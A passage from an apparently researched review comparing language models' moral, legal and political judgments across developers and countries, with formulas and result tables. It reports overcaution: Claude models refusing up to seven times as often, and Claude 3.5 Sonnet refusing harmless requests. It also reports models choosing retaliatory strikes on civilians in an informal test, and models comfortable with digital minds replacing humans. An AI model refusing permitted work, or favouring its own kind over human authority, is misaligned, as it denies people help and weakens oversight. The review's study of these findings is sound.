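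Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, supplied that comparison for everyday conflicts. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human judgments on each. They rewrote the posts to make it harder for models to recognize them, and asked ten models from six families whether the main person's behaviour was acceptable. For each dilemma they calculated

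gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that did|

The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as people became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". A user who asked about such a dilemma repeatedly would see little sign that people disagree about it.

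Pooling the ten models brought the range of verdicts hardly any closer to the human range than using the best single model, OpenAI's o1. The average gap was 0.22 for the pool and 0.23 for o1, although the ten models individually averaged 0.29. With the temperature set to zero, the pool's variety came almost entirely from differences between models, and the pool and o1 both had a gap of 0.29.

On the dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the pool had a gap of about 0.3, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80–20. Two answers from such a pool match about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while two people's answers match about half the time. With 32 answers per dilemma, random variation could produce a gap of up to about 0.1, but not 0.3.

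The models' reasons were also concentrated on fewer values. The ten most frequent values made up 82% of all value mentions in the models' reasons, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of mentions in the models' reasons and 5.5% in people's. Nine values were in both top tens, so the models' reasons repeated the most common values rather than introducing strange ones. These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because they compare ten models with a very large number of commenters. On a measure of variety within each dilemma, where 1 is the maximum, models scored 0.46 and people 0.57.

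The models could give more varied verdicts when instructed to. Russo and colleagues drew up sets of values from the commenters' reasons and told the models to judge by one set at a time, which cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08. The method had an advantage because the values came from the same people whose verdicts it was meant to match.

### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In a typical dilemma, the car can carry on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The experiment varied nine features, including the number of people, their age and whether they were obeying the law.

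Researchers summarize the answers as a score for each feature. The score for group size, for example, is the probability that a group is spared when it is the larger one minus the probability when it is the smaller one. A score of 1 means always sparing the larger group, 0 means that size makes no difference, and −1 means always sparing the smaller group. A model's distance from people is then

D = √[ Σ (aₖ − hₖ)² ]

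where aₖ is the model's score on feature k and hₖ is the average human score.

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four models and found that they mostly favored the same choices as people, but often more strongly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52 models. A few of its approximate scores show both similarities and differences between models from different companies.

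| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 | Above 0.7 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

All three models favour humans over pets more strongly than people do. All three also lean towards sparing less fit people, the opposite of the human preference. But they disagree sharply on whether to spare pedestrians or passengers, where people have almost no preference. This disagreement doesn't depend consistently on which company made the model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians, and one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash went from −0.7 to +0.7 in an update.

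Models' stronger preferences make their answers more predictable than people's. A score of 0.6 means people spare the humans about 80% of the time, so two people facing the same choice would agree roughly 68% of the time. At 0.9, a model spares the humans 95% of the time, and two of its answers would agree about 90% of the time. When several companies' models exaggerate the same human preference, they will also agree with each other more than people do. A survey of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes models' preferences as almost deterministic and people's as more graded.

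Larger models come closer to the human average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions and settings of models and found that

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people on average, and one 100 times larger is about 37% closer. Size explains half of the variation, though the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates. The trend may not apply to other kinds of moral question. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models moved further from the human average.

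When the human average only slightly favors one option, that is partly because people disagree, as with country averages on value surveys. A model can therefore favor the same option as the average while rarely giving the minority's answer.

Takemoto also found that the larger models' distances from people varied less, and suggests that large models may be converging on one moral profile or that each may be more consistent. The distances alone aren't enough to tell whether the models are converging, because two models about equally far from people can differ from them in opposite directions, as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro do on pedestrians and passengers. Comparing the large models' scores with one another on each feature would be a better test.

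Some of the convergence may also come from models reading the dilemmas more accurately rather than from shared values. In the 2023 study, PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group, but it often justified this by claiming that fewer people would die, apparently because it had misread which group was larger. As models make fewer such mistakes, their answers would become more alike even if the way they weigh lives stayed the same.

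### What counts as a reasonable amount?

Legal questions allow a finer comparison because the answers can be numbers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from six developers about 25 amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Courts often judge such matters by what is "reasonable", which leaves room for disagreement. The team put each question to each model 20 times and surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount. (The rest gave the ideal amount.)

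They measured variety with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |yᵢ − ỹ|

Here yᵢ is one answer and ỹ is the median answer. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes when a few answers are extreme. If the MAD is 0, at least half the answers are identical.

| Question | MAD, models | MAD, people |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a permit for a demonstration in a park | $0 | $75 |
| Extra costs on a $10,000 building contract | $0 | $500 |
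| Length of a traffic stop | 0 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 2 points | 5 points |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Lawyer's hourly fee for work for a charity | $50 | $40 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 60 days | 8 days |

The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, but the models weren't always the more uniform group. On the 22 questions for which the researchers list both groups' MADs, the models varied less than people on 13, the same amount on four and more on five. On the landlord question, which isn't among the 22, most models answered 24 hours.

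The models' answers are pooled across companies and repeated runs, so a MAD of 0 means that rival models usually gave the same number. They could do so without sharing a moral view. People's answers vary partly because many people don't know what a permit or a lawyer costs, while models were trained on a lot of text about both. The models also had to reply with a number and no reasoning, which may have encouraged round, conventional figures.

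Immigrant detention is an apparent exception mostly because the models gave much larger answers, with a median of 90 days against 10 for people. Relative to those medians, the MADs are 0.67 for models and 0.80 for people, so the models varied proportionally a little less. The difference between the medians is more striking. The models also allowed a longer wait before trial (12 weeks against 6) and longer bans on working for a competitor (12 months against 6), which doesn't fit well with the "libertarian" label from the Political Compass. Patel and colleagues caution that they didn't design the questions to measure political leanings and didn't ask about the participants' politics.

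### Which dilemmas show models to be more uniform than people?

On cases with an obvious answer, models can't agree with each other much more than people do, because people already agree. Pairs of people give the same answer 88% of the time on the ETHICS cases, so pairs of models can match at most 12 percentage points more often. The limit rises to 50 points when people are evenly split.

The Reddit conflicts leave more room, and data from Russo and colleagues offer a rough version of the human baseline that van Nuenen and Sachdeva lacked. If a share c of people give the majority verdict, two people chosen at random agree with probability

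c² + (1 − c)²

The 1,618 dilemmas fall almost equally into five bands, from those where 50–60% of people chose the majority verdict to those where 90–100% did. Averaged over the bands, two people would agree about 67% of the time. The four models in the other study would agree about 83% of the time on the same two-way choice, if the earlier estimate is right. The 16-point difference is uncertain because the two studies used different posts, and Russo's may include more divisive ones than usual. But it suggests that models can agree with each other less on Reddit conflicts than on ETHICS cases and still exceed people's rate of agreement by more.

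The evidence that models agree with each other more than people do is therefore strongest for everyday conflicts that divide people, and for questions that ask for an amount and have a conventional answer. It is weakest for trade-offs on which the models have strong but opposite preferences. For example, people are almost indifferent on average about whether a car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians, while some models strongly favour the passengers and others the pedestrians.

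## Which values separate one developer's models from another's?

Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much in predicting whether it would have a self-driving car spare pedestrians or passengers. A preference should count as a developer's only if that developer's models are close to each other on it and some distance from other companies' models. Testing this requires several models from each company and questions on which companies might differ.

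### Requests that force a choice

The largest such test is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude for *Values in the Wild*. For each pair, one of three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3) wrote a user's request that brought the two values into conflict. Each request also had two variants in which the user clearly favoured one value or the other. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

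In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, without a moral lesson. A third is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower rural prices for the sake of equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

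Twelve models answered every request: five versions of Claude, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale of possible answers for each value in the request, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used the scales to score the models' answers. They measured disagreement as

D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the 12 models' scores on the two values. They called disagreement high when D was at least 1.5, which can happen only if two of the models are at least 3 points apart.

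### Selected for disagreement

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied requests, nearly a quarter, produced high disagreement. The study is good evidence about what rival models disagree on, but very poor evidence about how often they disagree on what people actually ask them. The requests were designed to create conflicts, most come from a user with strong preconceptions, and the researchers favored divisive requests when they removed near-duplicates.

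The same applies to a larger figure, the 220,000 requests (73%) on which at least one pair of models differed significantly. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If pairs disagreed independently, each would need to disagree on only 2% of requests for 73% of requests to have at least one disagreement (1 − 0.98⁶⁶). The real rate must be higher, because one unusual answer creates disagreements with several models at once, but the 73% is still a poor guide to how often any two companies' models disagree.

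The threshold also favours some kinds of disagreement over others. If k of the 12 models give one score and the rest give another, g points away, then

s = g√(k(12 − k)) / 12

A single model can push s past 1.5 only if it is at the opposite end of the scale from the other 11, while a group of five can do so with a gap of about 3 points. Since five of the models are from Anthropic and five are from OpenAI, the selection tends to pick up requests that separate Claude or OpenAI's models from the rest, and to miss many on which only Gemini or only Grok differed.

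### Values that follow the company

To find out what the disagreements were about, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus name the distinctive values that each model expressed. They sorted these into 26 categories and counted them.

| Category of value | Models that expressed it most |
|---|---|
| Ethical responsibility | Claude models |
| Intellectual integrity and objectivity | Claude models |
| Efficiency and resource optimization | OpenAI models and Grok 4 |
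| Emotional depth and authentic connection | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Business effectiveness | No clear pattern by company |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | No clear pattern by company |
| Social equity and justice | No clear pattern by company |

Most of the values that differ consistently by company concern how to help someone, whether cautiously, rigorously, efficiently or warmly. Social equity and justice, the category in the table closest to ordinary politics, varied between individual models but not consistently by company. The internet pricing example sets social equity against business effectiveness, which also had no clear company pattern, so Claude Opus 4's answer probably shouldn't be read as Anthropic's position, or GPT-4.1's as OpenAI's.

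The patterns describe only two companies, because the study included just one model each from Google and xAI. Warmth, for example, could be typical of Google's models or only of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The counts also leave out values the models share. If all 12 models value honesty equally, it won't count as distinctive for any company. In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues point to two further problems: the list of values came from conversations with Claude, and the judges were mostly Claude models. A list drawn from conversations with Gemini might have separated the companies by different values.

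The models differed in how often they refused requests and in how they refused. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, but usually explained their concerns and offered another way to help. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusals without explanation. All 12 models refused more often than usual when a request involved a risk of child grooming, so the companies' limits overlap in at least one area.

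Grok 4 gave the most outlier answers, meaning answers whose scores differed significantly from those of at least nine of the other 11 models. For example, it was more willing than the others to write dark stand-up comedy about suicide. Grok can meet this definition more easily because it was its developer's only model in the test. When a Claude model answers as the other four Claude models do, it can differ from at most seven models, so that answer can't be an outlier. But this can't fully explain the ranking, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, ahead of Gemini, which was also its developer's only model in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests that later Claude models were much more willing to answer.

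### When one company's models disagree

Models from the same developer also gave sharply different answers. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 21,953 requests on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed by at least 3 points, and 9,245 on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet did.

One possible reason is that the developer's instructions are unclear. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. In 2025 it was the only detailed public document of its kind. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with the spec, and used the majority verdict. Answers that the judges found ambiguous counted as failures.

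| Requests (1,000 from each group) | All five models comply | Some comply, some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The study's headline finding is that violations are 5 to 13 times as common when models disagree. Here, as in the last column, a response counts as a violation only if all five models fail. The lower figure compares rates of 5.1% and 1.1%. The higher figure comes from a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, which had a violation rate of 9.7% when they were most divided and 0.7% when they were least divided.

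The researchers argue that when five models try different approaches and all fail, the document is probably at fault. They found contradictions in it. One principle requires models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict risky information, so no response fully complies when a user requests something dangerous that might be for legitimate research. In such cases, they write, models seem to take arbitrary positions.

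This probably explains some of the disagreement within OpenAI's range, but the middle column suggests that it isn't the main cause. On 77% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models, at least one model complied and at least one didn't, so an acceptable answer existed. Difficult requests could also cause both disagreement and failure without any flaw in the document. The judges often disagreed too (Fleiss' kappa 0.42). If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%.

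A difference between two companies' models needn't reflect a decision by either developer. The study couldn't check this for Anthropic, Google or xAI, because it tested compliance only with OpenAI's document.

### From choices to rankings

Another way to compare models is to work out which values each one ranks highest. The usual tool is a Bradley–Terry model, which turns a large number of either-or choices into scores. It gives every item a strength θ, and the probability of choosing item i over item j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

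P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose an AI model picks country A over country B in three out of four comparisons, and B over C in three out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in strength of ln 3, or about 1.1, so A's strength is 1.1 above B's and 2.2 above C's. The model should therefore pick A over C with odds of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is 90% of the time. If it usually picks C over A, its choices don't form a consistent ranking, and no set of strengths will fit them well.

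*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim's interim write-up of a small project, applied this method to the 43,960 high-disagreement requests that remained after near-duplicates were removed. Each request counted as a contest between its two values. Respect for copyright ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok 4. GPT-4.1 mini put several business values near the top, such as "customer service orientation". GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 both favored "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint", but Grok 4's preference was much stronger. GPT-4.1 mini's scores for the two values were 1.71 and −0.02, which means it would choose drama about 85% of the time on an evenly worded request. Grok 4's scores were 3.69 and −3.41, which means more than 99.9% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked restraint highly.

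Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, so values that one ranked highly tended to be ranked low by the other. This doesn't show that Anthropic and xAI have built models with opposite values, because Tim's data had been filtered in a way that favored disagreement. Suppose two models make the same choice in 80 contests out of 100, and a researcher keeps the 20 on which they differ and only five of the others. The models now agree only 20% of the time. Tim's filter was less extreme, as it used the spread among all 12 models.

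Some of the models hardly have a ranking of values to compare. Tim fitted the scores on 90% of the requests and used them to predict the choices on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% to 64% for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The choices of those three OpenAI models may depend more on the details of a request than on a general ranking of values. In longer conversations covering 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted the differences between some models but not others.

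### Favourite people and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scoring to rank people, companies and countries by how much AI models favour them. It adapts a method from the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering* and shows results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

The questions ask directly for a preference. For people, there are four, including which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing and which it cares about more. For companies, there are three, and for countries two, one of which asks whose growing influence on the world the model would more welcome. The model gives a brief reason and then its choice. Every pair appears in both orders, to cancel any habit of favouring the first name. The team then converts the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

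Elo = 1500 + 400θ / ln 10

In the three-country example, the strengths are 1.1, 0 and −1.1, and the ratings are about 1691, 1500 and 1309. Any country rated 191 points above another beats it three-quarters of the time.

Phan and colleagues report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". Models from different developers can also rank names in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another. One model might pick A over B 55% of the time and another 95%. The ratings are relative to the other names on the list, so a person can score 1700 points with two models even if one of them views everyone on the list unfavorably. The calculation excludes refusals, so a model's rating of a controversial politician could rest on the few comparisons it answered.

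Most of the dashboard compares one model per company, so it has the same problem the stress test had with Google and xAI. The ranking of people is the exception. The team also ran it on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can show whether two of Anthropic's models favour the same people.

CivAI's demonstration gives a simpler example of a preference that depends on the company. When asked for their favourite person, nearly all of the 20 models name Mahatma Gandhi, but the latest Grok models always name Elon Musk, who founded xAI, according to The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*. Asking only for a favourite probably makes the other companies' models look more alike than a full ranking would, since they could agree on Gandhi but disagree about everyone else.

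A developer's models don't always share the same preferences about countries. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a small informal test in which models led a country at war. The enemy was about to kill 1,000 of the country's civilians, and the only way to prevent it was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. GPT, Grok, Mistral and the Chinese model Kimi struck most of the time, whatever the enemy's nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 tries when the enemy civilians were American. It struck three times when they were Israeli, 13 times when they were French and 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian.

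The difference between 0 and 27 out of 32 tries per country is too large to be due to chance. But the pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent from Claude Opus 5.5, so testing only Sonnet would have made it look like a trait of Anthropic's models in general.

### Loyalty, authority and rules

Unlike these comparisons, Peter Kirgis's *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes people as well as 21 models: six from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. It uses moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which traces moral judgments to a handful of basic concerns. The models read 116 short descriptions of someone behaving badly or oddly and rated each from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). A nationally representative sample of Americans had already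 rated the same descriptions.

| Foundation | Example | Models' average rating, compared with Americans' |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway | More severe |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam | More severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party | More severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Less severe |
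| Authority | A girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after curfew | Less severe |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less severe |

For each developer and foundation, the difference from people is

Δ = (1 / n) Σ (s_q − h_q)

where s_q is the models' rating of description q, h_q is the average American's, and n is the number of ratings compared. The models still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. In earlier research with people, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more evenly, so the differences in the table amount to a shared lean in a liberal direction.

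The gap between models and people was widest on loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently. Kirgis reduced the ratings to the two dimensions that captured the most variation between models. The main dimension mostly reflected loyalty, and the second separated models that put more weight on sanctity from those that put more weight on fairness and liberty. Models from the same developer tended to cluster, and all of OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate group. Grok and Llama also differed from the others on breaches of mere convention, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. They rated these at least as harshly as people did, while the other developers' models rated them about 0.

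The clusters could partly come from how Kirgis collected the ratings. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he used the probabilities behind the answer, and for the other models he averaged ten answers. This can't be the main cause, because xAI's and OpenAI's models landed in different places. He suggests that the loyalty result arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The example fits this explanation, since the employee is being candid about his company, but the study didn't test it.

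For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average and gave less weight to loyalty and authority. Meta's, DeepSeek's and xAI's models were closer to that average than the recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the study doesn't compare the models with the spread of individual Americans around the average. Suppose Americans give an act an average rating of 2, and their ratings are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A model that rates the act 1.5 is more lenient than average, yet 62% of Americans are further from the average than the model is. The study is evidence that the models lean the same way and that developers' models differ, but it can't show whether the models vary less than people do.

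Models also differed in their attitudes to rules and authority in two other tests, although both are weaker evidence. In a February 2025 test of nine models, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek were especially attached to rules, while Grok and Llama scored high on self-direction, according to Smith School of Business. The models were more alike on other values. Their most common priority was care for everyone, and most put little value on gaining power. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports an exploratory test, designed to cost less than $20, on the long-term future of AI. Models from different companies gave surprisingly similar answers to many of the questions, and were relatively comfortable even with some futures in which digital minds replace biological humans. They disagreed more sharply about enforcing a pause in AI development and about human authority, and Anthropic's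 models stood out on the latter.

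## Do Chinese, European and open-weight models widen the range?

Most of the best-known chatbots come from American companies, which hire from the same places and answer to the same government. The findings of two large studies seem to conflict on whether models made elsewhere add variety. In one, Chinese models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. In the other, models from different parts of the world described politicians differently.

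### Chinese models on general moral questions

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two questionnaires to compare ten American models with ten Chinese ones from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and Moonshot. The first has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second has 19 World Values Survey (WVS) items on how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are. Each model answered 20 times, and the team compared its average answers with those of individual people: 517 Chinese and 515 Americans for the first questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans for the second.

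Some respondents give high ratings to everything. To remove this habit, the researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the cosine similarity, which after this rescaling is the same as an ordinary correlation:

r = Σ zᵢz′ᵢ / n

Here zᵢ is the model's rescaled rating of item i, z′ᵢ is the person's, and n is the number of items.

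On both questionnaires, the models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people, even though the comparisons with Chinese people used answers that the models gave in Chinese. On the WVS items, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. The published regression implies a gap of roughly 0.32 for the American models and 0.29 for the Chinese ones, so the gap was only about a tenth smaller for the Chinese models. This comparison excludes five models that refused some WVS items. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on the models' origin.

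The statements about care account for about a third of the gap on the moral questionnaire. Americans and models rated them higher than any other statements, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the WVS items, models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

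The moral questionnaire probably exaggerates the result, because even the Chinese participants' average answers matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people. But the gap was larger for all 20 models, so this can't explain the whole result. The WVS items don't have this problem.

The models can all be closer to Americans and still be far from each other. Across all versions of the WVS test, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.43. If two models each have a correlation of r with the same person, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is −0.63 for r = 0.43.

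Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, also found that Chinese models had no advantage in matching Chinese public opinion. They had eight models estimate percentages for the answers to 144 World Values Survey questions, and scored the match with each country from 0 to 1. When the questions were in English and no country was mentioned, the three Chinese models had an average match of 0.813 with the Chinese public, and the five other models had 0.812. The Chinese models matched Germans better, at 0.845. Even when the questions were in Chinese, GPT-4 and GPT-5 matched the Chinese public slightly better than any of the Chinese models.

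*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), a smaller comparison, reports that two Chinese models questioned in Chinese came close to Chinese cultural values when averaged together, but DeepSeek by itself did not.

### Politicians and disputes between countries

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, rather than answer a questionnaire. The requests, in up to six languages, were as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read the description and judged what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The team labelled the figures with 61 political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged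 the ratings for each tag.

The main difference between the combinations of model and language, which ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second difference, between criticism of China and support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to figures associated with support for Russia. Chinese models were less favourable to critics of China.

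The researchers also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of origin, and the researchers show only the 20 people with the largest differences in each direction, out of thousands. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes co-author Tijl De Bie as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

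Some of the most unusual models were also small. Teuken, a German model with 7 billion parameters designed to reflect European values, was an outlier in French and Spanish. Two models for Arabic speakers, one with 9 billion parameters, were at the conservative end. The team checked that the descriptions broadly matched Wikipedia, but a small model could still describe someone correctly and then misjudge the tone of its own text.

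Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. This was an early version of Grok that predated many of the tests in which Grok stood apart from the other American models.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested loyalty to countries more directly. They gave seven small open-weight models short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

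The scores below are log-odds. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. In the last column, the models gave a reason before choosing.

| Model | Developer's country | Immediate choice | Choice after a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
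| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.77 | −3.27 |

In the immediate choices, all four Chinese models were more favourable to China than any of the three Western ones. If origin made no difference, this would happen once in 35 times. But only Qwen clearly took China's side, and on this test it is the main reason Chinese models widen the range. The standard deviation is 0.84 among the three Western models, 1.59 with all four Chinese models added, and 0.94 with only the other three added.

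Even Qwen's preference depends on the format. After giving a reason, it chose China in only about half the cases, although its probabilities still favored China. GLM, another Chinese model, became more hostile to China than Llama was. Mistral's score is also uncertain, because in English it put only 9% of its probability on the permitted answers. But the test may understate national differences, since it left out Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang.

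Qwen's preference extended to invented countries, so it didn't come only from facts about real disputes. It favoured "Zhaodong", a Chinese-sounding name, the most and "Bretherland" the least. Before post-training, Qwen had no significant preference for or against China. Post-training moved six of the seven models, all except Yi, towards their makers' side, but the study can't show whether any company intended this. Pre-training may matter too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments' control of the media already affects models through their training data.

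### How both findings can hold

The studies cover different topics. A company can train a model to avoid praising Chinese dissidents without changing the model's views on divorce or casual sex. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) gives some evidence that the differences are this specific. It compared DeepSeek's judgments of what is acceptable with those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek differed most from the others on scenarios about institutions, including corruption and governance, when the questions were in Mandarin. The difference was modest (a rank correlation of 0.158), and the paper suggests it reflects political content moderation. DeepSeek's strong denial that Taiwan is an independent country fits this pattern.

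The two larger studies also use different comparisons. Haslett's team measured how close models are to people, while Buyl's team measured how models differ from each other and had no human baseline. Suppose Americans rate an act 8 out of 10 on average and Chinese people rate it 3, while American models rate it 8 and Chinese models rate it 7. The models differ in the direction their origins suggest, but the Chinese models are still much closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Chinese models can therefore add some variety without representing the Chinese public's views.

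How closely a model reflects its home country's views can also depend on the test. Buyl and colleagues describe Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as internationally oriented compared with Baidu's model. But in the disputes Bladon and Bent tested, a smaller version of Qwen 2.5 took China's side more strongly than any other model.

### A test of home-country bias

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested three open-weight models from the United States, Poland and China for home-country bias. The models answered one World Values Survey question, on how important God is in a person's life from 1 to 10, as 63 invented people who varied by country, age, sex and education. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between these answers and those of real people from the same groups, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which isn't in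 the latest wave of the survey.

| Model | Distance from Chinese people | From Slovaks | From Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model matched its home population best, and Qwen matched Chinese people worst of all. About half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest score, but Qwen usually chose 7 or 8 when answering as a Chinese person.

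This is good evidence that a small Chinese model can be bad at imitating Chinese people, but we can learn little from it about the models' own values, because they were playing roles. Qwen was also by far the smallest of the three, so its poor result could just as well be due to its size as to its training.

As in the OpinionQA comparisons, the distances penalize models for giving uniform answers. The paper reports that Gemma gave 7 for nearly everyone, but this can't be true for its Chinese roles. The Chinese average was 2.8, so answering 7 every time would give a distance of at least about (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47, more than twice the reported figure.

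### Open weights or small size?

In the clearest comparison of open and closed models, Barmettler gave the Swiss policy questionnaire to 66 models, 26 of them open. All 66 fell in one narrow region to the left of parliament's centre. Neither a model's country nor whether it was open predicted its position (p = 0.87 for both). On the main left-right axis, the distance between the models' average and parliament's centre was 3.64 times the standard deviation of the models' scores, so the shared lean was much larger than the typical difference between models.

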